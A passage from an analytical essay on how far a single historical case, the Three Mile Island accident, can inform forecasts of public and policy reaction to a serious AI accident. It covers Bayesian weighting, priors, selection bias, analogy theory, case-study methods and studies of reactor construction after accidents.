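Here *N* is the number of old cases and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the old frequency is from the new one and is zero when they are equal. If the frequencies are equal, the best weight is 1 and the old cases count in full. If they differ, the old cases together can never be worth more than 1 ÷ (2 × *D*) new ones, however many there are. Suppose that half of all reactor accidents provoke a strong reaction but only 30% of AI accidents do. Then *D* is about 0.087 and the limit is just under six, so a forecaster would learn about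 as much from a thousand reactor accidents as from six AI accidents.

The formula is hard to use in practice because calculating *D* requires knowing how often the public reacts to AI accidents, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out. Reznik also derived the general result for large samples, so it is a rough guide at best for a single case. The weight doesn't have to be exact, which may be the more useful finding. Doubling the best weight makes the predictions only slightly worse, so the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 matters little. With a uniform prior, those weights give probabilities of 57% and 60%.

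We mostly can't learn from the data how much weight to give a historical case, as Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) show in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*. They took two trials of the same pair of drugs for a gut infection, with more than 500 patients in each and almost identical results. They began by treating every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the match between the trials barely changed this. Even with unlimited patients and a perfect match, the average weight would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6. They explain that two trials are only two data sets, however many patients each contains. A clear conflict between old and new data can push the weight towards zero, but agreement between two sources is only weak evidence that they belong together. A forecaster with a single reactor accident therefore has to set the weight by judging how similar reactor accidents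 and AI accidents are, and people can dispute the grounds for that judgement.

### Where the prior comes from

The updated probability depends heavily on the prior, so it matters where the prior comes from. Skillful Reasoning's *The Problem of the Priors* describes the usual sources. Sometimes the chance is known, as with a fair die, and sometimes there is a record of past frequencies. When there is neither, many people use the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability.

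The principle of indifference assigns the same probability to each possibility, so it gives contradictory answers when the possibilities are listed differently. If the options are "a new law" and "no new law", the chance of a law is 50%. If they are "a strong law", "a weak law" and "no new law", it is 67%, even though nothing about the world has changed. Philosophers have not agreed on how to choose between the lists.

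Under the Beta-binomial rule, the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), carries the weight of two observations, twice that of the case the forecaster is about to add. It can still seem like the modest choice, because it appears to favour no frequency over any other. Zhu and Lu (2004) wrote *The Counter-intuitive Non-informative Prior for the Bernoulli Family* for statistics teachers to correct this impression. They show that flat priors aren't necessarily uninformative, or vice versa.

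The papers on relevance weights use several different "vague" priors. In his worked example for yes-or-no data, Reznik uses Beta(½, ½), known as the Jeffreys prior. Pawel and colleagues use Beta(0, 0), and *Hi3+3* uses Beta(0.005, 0.005). In a medical trial the choice hardly matters. One of the drug trials that Pawel and colleagues discuss had 214 events among 302 patients, and both Beta(0, 0) and Beta(1, 1) put the rate at about 71%. With a single case the choice is almost everything:

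| "Vague" prior | After one strong reaction | After the same case at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 67% | 57% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 75% | 62% |
| Beta(0.005, 0.005) | 99.5% | 98% |
| Beta(0, 0) | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows are absurd forecasts, and the relevance weight barely corrects them. Discounting a case helps only if the forecaster has something else to base the forecast on. Someone who claims no prior opinion about how the public reacts to accidents, and then learns about Three Mile Island, would have to expect a strong reaction nearly every time, even after discounting the case as mostly irrelevant.

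Laplace's rule assumes more ignorance than anyone really has. Laplace knew that it gave far too low a probability of sunrise for anyone who understood why the sun rises, and it likewise ignores what people know about politics and the press. For warning shots, the best prior is probably the frequency in a broad class of accidents, held with wide uncertainty. If that class includes Three Mile Island, updating on the accident again would count it twice. This mistake is easy to make because most people who forecast from the accident had heard of it long before they wrote down a prior, and it had probably already shaped their sense of how the public behaves.

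### What happens when the forecaster picks a famous case

The calculations so far also assume that the forecaster found the case without knowing its outcome. But the 2022 author chose Three Mile Island because the public reacted. Choosing a case for its outcome weakens it as evidence, and a short calculation shows by how much.

Take two rival views. On one, strong reactions are common and follow 60% of serious accidents. On the other, they are rare and follow 10%. If a forecaster draws one accident at random and finds a strong reaction, the likelihood ratio in favour of "common" is 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. Now suppose that the forecaster instead looks through *N* accidents for one with a strong reaction and reports that one. The evidence is now that the list contained at least one strong reaction. If each accident has a chance *p* of provoking one, independently of the others, the probability of finding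 at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The likelihood ratio becomes:

[1 − (1 − 0.6)^*N*] ÷ [1 − (1 − 0.1)^*N*]

As *N* grows, the top and the bottom both approach 1, and so does the ratio.

| Accidents searched | Likelihood ratio for "common" | Finishing point from a start of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 86% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 61% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 50 | 1.01 | 50% |

Someone who searches 50 accidents is almost certain to find a dramatic public reaction whichever view is right, so finding one is no reason to prefer either view. This is true even if the forecaster doesn't search deliberately. Journalists, filmmakers and historians have already sorted through the past century's accidents, and a forecaster who picks the first one that comes to mind is using the results of their search.

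The accidents that the forecaster passed over are also evidence. Suppose only one of the ten accidents on the list provoked a strong reaction. That result is about 250 times more likely if strong reactions are rare than if they are common, so the full list strongly favours "rare", even though the famous case on its own seemed to favour "common". This is the best reason to look for accidents that provoked little reaction before drawing any conclusion from the famous one.

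Selection bias is less of a problem for claims about how a reaction develops, because nobody chose Three Mile Island for the mistake about the hydrogen bubble or for the timing of the film.

### One case and the variation between cases

A forecaster also needs to know how much reactions differ from one accident to the next, because a single case is an excellent guide if they hardly differ and nearly useless if they differ a lot. The forecaster can't calculate the standard measure of spread from one case, because it requires dividing by the number of cases minus one, which is zero.

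The problem is just as bad for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose that in one world every serious accident has a 50% chance of provoking a strong reaction, whatever the technology. In another world, half of all technologies always provoke one and the other half never do. A single strong reaction to a reactor accident is equally likely in both worlds, so it can't help us tell them apart. Yet the next reactor accident has a 50% chance of provoking a strong reaction in the first world and is certain to provoke one in the second. The chance for an AI accident is 50% in both, as if Three Mile Island had never happened. More detail about the accident doesn't help either, because the dozens of opinion polls and the commission's 150 depositions all describe one event.

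A well-known result seems to contradict this. Wall, Boen and Tweedie (2001), in *An Effective Confidence Interval for the Mean with Samples of Size One and Two*, show that a single observation from a normal distribution can give a finite confidence interval for the average, even when the spread is unknown. If the observation is *x*, the 95% interval is *x* plus or minus 9.68 times the absolute value of *x*. Portnoy (2019), in *Invariance, Optimality, and a 1-Observation Confidence Interval for a Normal Mean*, recalls that the statistician Charles Stein presented a version of this result as "an amusing problem" to a class at Stanford in 1965.

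Rodríguez explains why the interval works in *Confidence Intervals From One Observation*. It misses the true average only if the observation lands many times closer to zero than to the average. If the spread is small, the observation will usually land near the average, so it won't be close to zero unless the average is too. If the spread is large, observations scatter so widely that few land near zero. The risk of a miss is highest in between, when the average is roughly one standard deviation from zero. Even then, a statistician can make the risk as low as they like by choosing a large enough multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, the interval covers the true average at least 90% of the time.

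The result is valid but nearly useless to a forecaster. Suppose that Three Mile Island reduced support for new reactors by 10 points, a middling reading of the polls, and that drops in support after accidents follow a normal distribution. The 95% interval for the average change then runs from a rise of 87 points to a fall of 107. Only 57% of people supported new reactors before the accident, so support could not have fallen by more than 57 points, and the interval includes every possible fall. Rodríguez also gives an interval for the spread, which here would run from zero to 170 points.

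The interval can be much narrower if the forecaster measures distance from their own guess instead of from zero. The guarantee holds for any reference point chosen before seeing the data. Someone who had guessed an 8-point fall and then saw a 10-point fall could multiply the 2-point difference by 5, add and subtract the result from 10, and get a 90% interval from 0 to 20 points. Rodríguez notes that the best reference point is the forecaster's best prior guess, and that this seems to bring Bayesian reasoning into a method meant to avoid it.

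Madore reached a similar conclusion in astronomy, where there may be only one measurement of a star's brightness. He shows that one observation can give a usable estimate of the spread if we assume enough about the population it came from. With the same 10-point fall, a 50% interval for the average runs from about 6 to 14 points if falls are evenly spread between zero and some maximum. If we instead assume that small falls are common and large ones increasingly rare, the same observation gives an interval of about 3 to 17 points.

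A few more cases narrow the estimate a great deal. The standard 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the average with two observations, and 4.3 with three. Wall, Boen and Tweedie found that their method can sometimes improve on the standard interval with two observations, but not with three or more. For reactions to accidents, forecasters have to estimate the spread from measurements across many events.

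### Should dramatic events change our minds?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Against learning from dramatic events*, thinks that people usually learn far too much from single events. His main example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He imagines someone undecided between two theories, one in which the chance of a laboratory leak causing a pandemic is 33% per decade and one in which it is 10%. Averaging the two gives about 21%. If this person learns that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, they should give the first theory a 76% probability, and their forecast for the next decade should rise to 27.5%. If they learn that it didn't, the forecast should fall to 20%. Anyone who would restrict dangerous research at 27.5% should probably also do so at 20%, so the answer matters less than people think.

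The arithmetic uses the same rule as before. The likelihood ratio is 0.33 ÷ 0.10 = 3.3, which is fairly strong evidence about the theories. But the forecast moves by only six or seven percentage points because the theories give fairly similar forecasts.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argues that a careful analyst could have used the record of smaller attacks to predict an enormous one about every 50 years. That analyst would have prepared in advance and kept roughly the same policy afterwards. He also describes a community of 10,000 people in which, on survey evidence, about 1,000 have probably sexually harassed someone. A news story about one of them should not change anyone's view of the community, because everyone should already have expected many such cases. This is selection on the outcome again, since a reporter with about 1,000 cases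 to choose from was certain to find one.

Scott Alexander thinks that people who learn too much from one disaster tend to overcorrect and cause the opposite one. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, many in the effective altruism movement concluded that companies need strong boards and that people should call out deceptive executives early. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive in 2023, they drew nearly the opposite lessons. He advises people "not to update much on single events". *Against Recent Events* makes a related argument, that all of human history is far better evidence than recent events. It also warns that most people who play down recent events do so because they dislike what those events seem to show.

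A good reply is that a small update is right for someone whose prior was already reasonable, but an event can also show that the prior was wrong. Alexander accepts part of this. He lists exceptions for events that expose a flaw in the forecaster's model and for events that seemed so unlikely that a single instance warrants a big change. The many people who have never thought about how often laboratories leak, or who have assumed that scientists are too careful to let it happen, may need to change their minds a lot.

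Suppose a forecaster is confident that only about 1% of accidents provoke a strong reaction, a belief represented as Beta(1, 99). One strong reaction raises the forecast to only 2%, even though the forecaster has seen something they thought had a one in 100 chance. Most people would start to doubt their original belief. If the forecaster had instead allowed a 5% chance that this belief was wrong and the true rate was 50%, the starting forecast would have been about 3%, and one strong reaction would have raised it to 37%.

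In all these examples, one strong reaction raises the forecast by the variance of the prior divided by its mean. The variance measures how uncertain the forecaster was about the true frequency. The two theories in Alexander's example are fairly close together, so their variance is small and the forecast barely moves. A forecaster with a Beta(1, 9) prior goes from 10% to 18%. Another forecaster might also start at 10%, but because they are 80% sure that the public never reacts strongly and 20% sure that it does so half the time. One strong reaction rules out "never" and raises this forecast to 50%. Both updates are correct, and the second is larger because that forecaster was more uncertain about the true frequency.

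The disagreement is therefore mostly about how uncertain people were, or ought to have been, before the event. Alexander writes as if a sensible person already has a decent estimate of the frequency. That seems right for terrorist attacks and mass shootings, which have long records. It seems less convincing for the public's reaction to an AI disaster, where the range of reasonable estimates is very wide. A first clear warning shot might justify a large change in the forecast for the next one, even for someone who accepts all his arithmetic.

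Alexander's essay is also about what a careful person should conclude from an event, and he doesn't expect the public to reason that way. He thinks dramatic events matter because they help people coordinate. Many people in Hollywood already knew about sexual abuse there before the accusations against Harvey Weinstein, but the scandal convinced those who wanted change that others would now support them. If he is right, the reaction to an AI accident will depend less on what the accident reveals than on how many people already want something done. This fits both the 2022 author's 90% claim and the large anti-nuclear rally that followed Three Mile Island.

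A person who expected in 1978 that the next reactor accident would pass quietly had good reason to reconsider after Three Mile Island the following spring. The case for a large update is much weaker for a forecaster who picks that accident from history today because of the reaction it caused. If a reaction has a one in 100 chance of following any given accident, it is very surprising after the only accident examined, but there is a 39% chance that at least one of 50 accidents would provoke it.

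## When a past case bears on a new one

A forecaster who gives Three Mile Island a relevance weight of 0.3 is judging how closely it resembles an AI accident in the ways that matter. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to work out what makes such judgements reasonable.

In a basic argument from analogy, one case (the source) resembles another (the target) in several known respects. The source has some further feature, so the target probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from 1785, when the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and sometimes have moons, as the Earth does, and concluded that they might well have inhabitants. Galileo used an argument of the same form to infer, correctly, that the moon has mountains, so the form alone can't separate good analogies from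 bad ones.

### Why counting similarities doesn't work

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the parts of an analogy their usual names in 1921. The positive analogy is everything we know the two cases share, and the negative analogy is every known difference between them. The neutral analogy is whatever we know about the past case but haven't established for the new one. Reactors and advanced AI are both complicated technologies that few outsiders understand, which is part of the positive analogy. Radiation is part of the negative analogy. A sharp fall in public support, which the forecaster wants to predict, stays in the neutral analogy until a serious AI accident happens.

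Many similarities between two cases are irrelevant, so counting similarities and differences is a poor way to judge whether one case bears on the other, though textbooks often advise something similar. For example, the relation "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of one colour tend to live in groups, but nobody would conclude from this similarity that lines of equal length do too.

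Some differences between two cases make the argument from one to the other stronger. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which makes simple life on Mars a little more plausible. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does today. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths. An AI accident that killed hundreds of people would therefore resemble it less than one that killed nobody, but would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

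### Causes and facts

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, suggested in 1966 that we set out an analogy as a table with one column for each case. The horizontal relations are similarities between the cases, such as both technologies being hard for outsiders to understand. The vertical relations are causes within each case, such as confused statements by officials frightening the public. Hesse thought a good analogy needs both. She also rejected any analogy in which the new case lacks something essential to the cause in the known one. For example, physicists once treated heat as a fluid, but gave this up when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

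Psychologists also emphasize relations. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. By this definition, an AI model can be analogous to a reactor even though the two look nothing alike.

Hesse's demand for a known cause may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He knew that metal points attracted electricity and guessed that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he had no causal theory linking the 12 properties to attraction by points. But Franklin also called for an experiment to test his guess, and someone forecasting the reaction to an AI disaster can't run one.

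The philosopher Paul Bartha offers a more flexible test with two conditions, which he restates in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). The person making the argument must say clearly how the known similarities are connected to the predicted feature in the source, and nothing we know about the target should prevent the same connection from holding there. The connection can be a cause, an explanation, a statistical pattern or a mathematical proof. For Three Mile Island, a forecaster would have to say why the public reacted in 1979 and then look for anything about AI that would prevent the same connection from holding.

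John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that any general test will work. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he argues that particular facts about the two cases justify an analogy. Galileo saw points of light appear on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and then grow until they joined it. Mountain tops on Earth light up in the same way at dawn. According to Norton, this resemblance did little to support the conclusion that the moon has mountains. Galileo needed the fact that straight rays of sunlight were producing shadows on the moon, and he could just as easily have compared the moon to a face turning towards a lantern.

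Engineers treat analogies this way too. The Reynolds analogy lets them use the friction on a fluid flowing through a pipe to estimate how quickly the fluid loses heat. It works roughly for gases in turbulent flow, but it fails for turbulent liquids and for any fluid in smooth flow. Engineers found these limits by measuring, and a list of similarities between heat and friction would not have revealed them.

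Bartha accepts that there is no universal rule, but he objects that Norton's account fits only some analogies. Often the shared fact is what the argument is meant to establish, so it can't also be the starting point. Forecasts of public reaction to AI accidents have this problem, because they depend on a fact like "people respond to accidents in any technology they don't understand through the same process". Nobody has established this, and a person who cites Three Mile Island is usually trying to persuade us of it.

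Norton's account is still useful here because it gives forecasters a reason to look for evidence. Someone who doubts the analogy between AI and nuclear power can study how people respond to AI incidents, which will settle more than arguing further about whether the two are alike.

An analogy can also support two different conclusions: that an idea deserves to be taken seriously, or that it has a particular probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping these separate because it is hard to translate one into the other. Darwin thought the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", which was enough to justify testing it against other facts. Three Mile Island likewise gives campaigners and officials good reason to take seriously the possibility of a sharp public reaction to an AI accident, and perhaps to make cheap preparations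 for one, but it is not enough to defend a forecast that such a reaction is 70% likely.

### A reactor accident and an AI accident compared

To apply these ideas, we need to list the features that plausibly caused the reaction in 1979 and ask whether an AI accident would have them. Two studies help with the comparison. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines early attempts to control nuclear weapons and lists how AI differs.

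| Feature in 1979 | Likely role in the reaction | Present for an AI accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear left by Hiroshima and weapons tests | Made people ready to believe the worst about a reactor | Mostly absent. Vermeer thinks AI might never inspire the same fear, though fiction and expert warnings may partly replace it. |
| A danger that people could picture | Made the threat easy to explain on the news | Depends on the accident. Zaidi and Dafoe think AI accidents are harder to imagine, but a long blackout is not. |
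| Families who might have to leave home | Turned a technical fault into a personal threat | Usually absent, because most AI accidents would have no single site |
| Experts who were visibly confused for days | Damaged trust in the people in charge | Quite likely, because developers often can't explain what their systems do |
| An organised opposition | Turned worry into rallies and political pressure | Partly present. Some groups already want a halt, but it's unclear how broad their support is. |
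| A regulator with power over every plant | Made most of the new rules and gave the industry a reason to police itself | Absent. The United States has no equivalent of the NRC for AI. |
| Weak demand for new reactors | Made it easy for utilities to stop building | Absent. Investment in AI is enormous. |

The middle column is the least certain part of the table. Bartha's test requires a clear connection in the source case, but historians still disagree about what drove the reaction to Three Mile Island. The analogy with AI is poor if the threat to families mattered most, but much better if the confusion among experts did. More information about AI won't settle this, because the uncertainty is about what caused the reaction in 1979.

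The rows also bear on different outcomes. The first five mostly concern public opinion, and an AI accident could plausibly share several of them. The regulator matters for new rules and self-regulation. Most of the changes at American reactors came about through it, and AI has no equivalent. Weak demand helps explain why reactor building ended, but AI doesn't face weak demand. A forecaster should therefore give the case a different weight for each outcome, perhaps 0.3 for a shift in opinion, 0.1 for new rules and almost zero for a collapse in investment.

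A public reaction isn't always less likely when the new case lacks a feature of the past one. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 gave people in Oregon no reason to think about leaving home, but an AI accident with no single site could worry people everywhere.

### The dispute over single cases

Social scientists have long disagreed about whether a single case can test a theory. The political scientist Harry Eckstein argued in *Case Study and Theory in Political Science* (1975) that it can, if the case is the right one. In a least-likely case, everything except the theory suggests that the predicted outcome won't happen, so the theory passes a hard test if it does. A most-likely case is one where everything favours the predicted outcome, so its absence counts strongly against the theory.

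Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, made a similar defence in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006). He describes a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents cause brain damage in workers. The clinic chose a single workplace, one that followed all the safety rules, instead of sampling many. If workers there had brain damage, workers in less careful places probably did too.

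Whether Three Mile Island is a least-likely case, or hard test, depends on the theory. Nobody died at the time, so it was a hard test of the claim that a public reaction doesn't require many deaths. But a protest movement, a hit film about a meltdown and talk of evacuation already made a strong reaction likely, so it was an easy test of the claim that serious accidents provoke one. The Browns Ferry fire was a most-likely case, or easy test, for the claim that controversy beforehand is enough to turn an accident into a political crisis, but no crisis followed.

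The best-known reply to Eckstein is in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a textbook by Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba that applies statistical reasoning to research on small numbers of cases. It gives three reasons why a single observation can't properly test a theory: few outcomes have just one cause, measurements are unreliable, and chance affects social events even when measurement is perfect. All three apply to Three Mile Island. The reaction has several competing explanations, the polls disagree about how far support fell, and the film could easily have opened six months later.

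John Gerring, another political scientist, took a position between the two in *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good For?* (2004). He thinks single cases are better for learning how a cause works than for measuring how large its effect usually is, and better suited to claims about what always happens than to claims about what tends to happen. Nearly all claims about public reactions are about what tends to happen, so even this fairly sympathetic account gives a forecaster little help.

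The two sides disagree less than they seem to. King, Keohane and Verba objected to relying on a single observation, and advised researchers with one case to look for more observations within it. Flyvbjerg's clinic could reach a conclusion from one workplace partly because we already know a lot about how chemicals affect the body, and that knowledge applies to workers everywhere. We know much less about how accidents affect public opinion.

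Organisations that rarely have accidents face the same problem, and they can't wait for a larger sample. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, describes how they cope. Some examine one event in great detail and from several points of view. Others study "near-histories", events that almost happened, as airlines do with near collisions. In effect, this treats what happened as one of a range of possible outcomes.

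The accident at Three Mile Island could have gone several other ways. At Davis-Besse, an operator stopped a similar accident by closing a valve in time, and the public barely noticed. A full evacuation around Three Mile Island might have made the public reaction much stronger. A forecaster who considers both possibilities will be less inclined to assume that a reactor accident naturally produces the reaction that Three Mile Island did.

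March, Sproull and Tamuz also point out that a near miss can be read as evidence that disaster was close or that the safeguards worked. People tend to choose the reading that fits what they already believed, so near misses are more useful for widening a forecast's range than for shifting it in one direction.

### Looking inside the episode

Zaidi and Dafoe try to learn more from a single case by looking at the decisions within it. They study the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan, and the talks had failed by the end of the year.

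They warn that the episode is to some extent a single observation, because one large shock could have changed how it ended. They therefore advise against relying mainly on the outcome as evidence. They instead study how officials responded to information, formed beliefs and chose strategies, which provides many observations. They find, for example, that proposals that would normally seem extreme won serious support, that some supporters were cynical, and that officials mostly proceeded without a clear plan.

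This remedy is sensible, but it limits what forecasters can take from a past case. Most people who cite a past accident want to predict an outcome, such as whether a law will pass, and Zaidi and Dafoe advise against relying on the outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe also judge that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail. If so, the outcome was less fragile than their warning implies, but many of those reasons, such as growing mistrust between Washington and Moscow after the war, were specific to that period and are of little use in predicting reactions to AI.

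Political scientists have a more formal method for using evidence from inside a case, called process tracing. The researcher asks which intermediate steps should have occurred if a causal claim is true, then looks for them. Two of the standard tests are easy to express with likelihood ratios. A hoop test looks for evidence that is very likely to exist if the claim is true, so the claim must pass to remain plausible. Passing supports the claim only slightly, because the evidence might well exist even if the claim is false. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Finding that evidence strongly supports the claim, but not finding it weakens the claim only slightly, because true claims often leave no such evidence.

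One example is the claim that *The China Syndrome* made support for nuclear power fall further than the accident alone would have. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if it is false | Likelihood ratio after passing | Likelihood ratio after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the film was already popular before the accident | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
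| Smoking gun: support fell sharply between the film's release and the accident | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.72 |

The film was popular, so the claim passes the hoop test, and a forecaster who started at 50% should move to about 61%. Passing the smoking-gun test would raise this to 94%, but Harris took no poll between the film's release and the accident. The claim has neither passed nor failed that test, so the forecast should stay at about 61%.

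The polls do allow another test. If the film worked by convincing people that reactors were dangerous, the share who told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe" should have risen clearly, but it barely rose. Suppose such a small rise had a 20% chance if the film worked in this way and a 50% chance if it made no difference. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, and the forecast falls from 61% to 39%.

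This counts against one version of the claim. The film could still have strengthened the reaction by giving reporters a ready-made story, or by encouraging people who already opposed nuclear power to join a protest. A researcher could test these versions by checking how often early news reports mentioned the film, or by comparing countries where it had already opened with those where it hadn't. Process tracing is useful partly because people who use it have to say which version they mean.

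### From one well-understood case to the next

Even if further research made us 95% sure that *The China Syndrome* strengthened the reaction in 1979, we would still need to know whether a film would do the same after an AI accident. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 50% chance if the film mattered in 1979 and a 30% chance if it didn't. If the forecaster is 50% sure that the film mattered, the forecast for AI is 40%. At 95% sure, the forecast rises to 49%, and no further research on 1979 can raise it above 50%.

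The observations within a case also share background conditions. Throughout the accident, the same president was in office, inflation was high, and most Americans got their television news from three networks. These conditions may have affected the reaction a great deal, but they didn't change during the episode, so a researcher needs accidents that happened under different conditions to learn how much they mattered.

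Reports written for governments often draw on history despite this difficulty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes case comparison as a way "to predict potential outcomes in new domains". It adds that no two situations involving technological change are entirely parallel. Its main cases are the early internet, the tobacco industry and the energy industry's knowledge of climate change. It focuses on critical junctures, moments when regulation could have changed what happened.

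That choice makes sense for officials who want to know what to do, but it would mislead a forecaster. If researchers study only the moments when regulation could have made a difference, readers may conclude that such moments are common. Some reviewers of the draft objected to the cases themselves, arguing that AI companies have been more open about safety than tobacco and oil companies were. The paper disclaims any suggestion that AI firms share those companies' motives, but those motives helped cause the companies' behavior. Tobacco firms hid their own research because it threatened sales, and whether AI firms would do the same depends largely on whether they face similar pressures.

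The California report also notes that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. That prediction comes from physics, so it needs no precedent. People have no comparable theory for predicting public reactions, so they turn to history.

Vermeer is more cautious and concludes that AI is like all four of the technologies in the RAND report "and none of them". He thinks the best comparison depends on how AI develops. If AI proves very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, nuclear controls are a useful model. If it is dangerous but cheap, genetic engineering may be a better one. This is close to what Bartha recommends, because Vermeer matches cases on the features that made a policy work. He also thinks a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement about the risks, but says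 an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic danger might change that. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, and the four histories wouldn't support an estimate.

### Uses that don't need a close resemblance

Many writers think the nuclear comparison is valuable even though AI and nuclear technology differ greatly. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. The works cover the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz mainly found that researchers use the comparison for several purposes that don't depend on a close similarity.

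Researchers can borrow concepts from a past case. Some have adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers deter each other because each could destroy the other, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Differences between the old and new technologies can also show what to avoid. Many authors doubt that a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work for AI, because software is harder to monitor than uranium. Researchers also use nuclear history to widen the range of policies people will discuss. American officials once seriously considered giving up their monopoly on the atomic bomb, so an international monopoly over AI hardware may seem less absurd.

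Hatz is right that critics can't dismiss all this work by listing differences between AI and nuclear weapons. But her review can't show how often the comparison is useful. She included only works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, which would leave out most researchers who tried the comparison and gave up on it. She also acknowledges that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about relying on a single case.

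Her defence works less well for forecasting. A forecaster can use a concept such as deterrence to describe a rivalry between two AI powers even if the rivalry is not causally similar to the Cold War. But to predict from Cold War history whether the threats would actually deter anyone, the forecaster has to assume that governments would respond to sabotage of data centres much as they responded to the threat of nuclear war.

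The cautionary lessons are often forecasts themselves. Several researchers take the failure of the Baruch Plan as a warning against agreements that would lock in one country's lead in AI. Their warning is a prediction that rivals would reject such an agreement, as the Soviet Union did, and it is only as reliable as the comparison between the Soviet Union in 1946 and China today. The doubts about an atomic energy agency for AI are better supported, because they rest mainly on a fact about software that we can check without relying on history.

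A single past case helps forecasters most by widening the range of policies they consider, because one case is enough to show that a policy is possible. For example, a forecaster who has considered only new laws as a response to an AI accident should add industry-run inspections after learning about INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body. To estimate how likely such inspections are, they would need to know how other industries responded to their own accidents, including the industries that did nothing.

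## What other accidents and disasters show

Economists and political scientists have compared how dozens of countries responded to the major reactor accidents. They disagree about Three Mile Island, largely because they counted different things.

### Reactor accidents and reactor building

Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, followed 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and recorded how much reactor capacity each one began building every year. She chose her accidents by how severe they were, without regard to what followed. Three publicly known accidents in those years rate 5 or higher on the seven-point International Nuclear Event Scale: Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. (Two Soviet accidents would rate as high, but the authorities kept them secret, so they could not have caused a public reaction.)

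She predicted each country's construction starts from its starts and energy use in the previous year, then tested whether starts fell short of the prediction after each accident. Worldwide, the estimated effect of Three Mile Island was −0.02 on a logarithmic scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect of Chernobyl was −0.82, or −0.54 when she allowed for a steady downward trend. She takes the −0.82 to mean that countries would have started 82% more capacity without Chernobyl, but on a logarithmic scale it means that starts were about 56% lower. The 56% is itself rough, because at least half of the yearly figures were zero, so she had to add one megawatt to each before taking its logarithm.

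The worldwide estimate of zero effect for Three Mile Island averages large national effects in opposite directions. Reactor construction starts collapsed in the United States after 1979 but rose in South Korea. These national results are uncertain, though. Csereklyei allowed the effect of each accident to last for a different time in each country, and chose the best-fitting durations from 30,504 combinations per country. A search that wide will find patterns in noise, and it produced some absurd results, such as an effect of the Swiss accident on Russian reactor construction that lasted until 2005. She calls some of the national results highly questionable and relies on the worldwide estimate instead. But that estimate uses the same durations, so it is probably less certain than it looks.

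The collapse in American reactor construction can also be explained without an accident. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, so construction starts would probably have stopped by around 1979 anyway. Csereklyei tested whether interest rates and inflation could explain the fall, and they made almost no difference. She didn't test spare generating capacity, which is the best evidence that the industry would have stopped building without an accident.

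Fuhrmann (2012), in *Splitting Atoms*, studied 129 countries from 1965 to 2000. As Csereklyei describes his results, countries became significantly less likely to build reactors after Three Mile Island as well as after Chernobyl. He found that accidents had the largest effect in democracies and in countries that had not invested in nuclear energy before. The effect on that second group may explain why his results differ from Csereklyei's. If Three Mile Island deterred a country from building its first reactor, that country would count in Fuhrmann's data but would probably be missing from Csereklyei's, which cover countries with nuclear programmes. His estimate may also reflect other changes around 1979, such as in the cost of borrowing.

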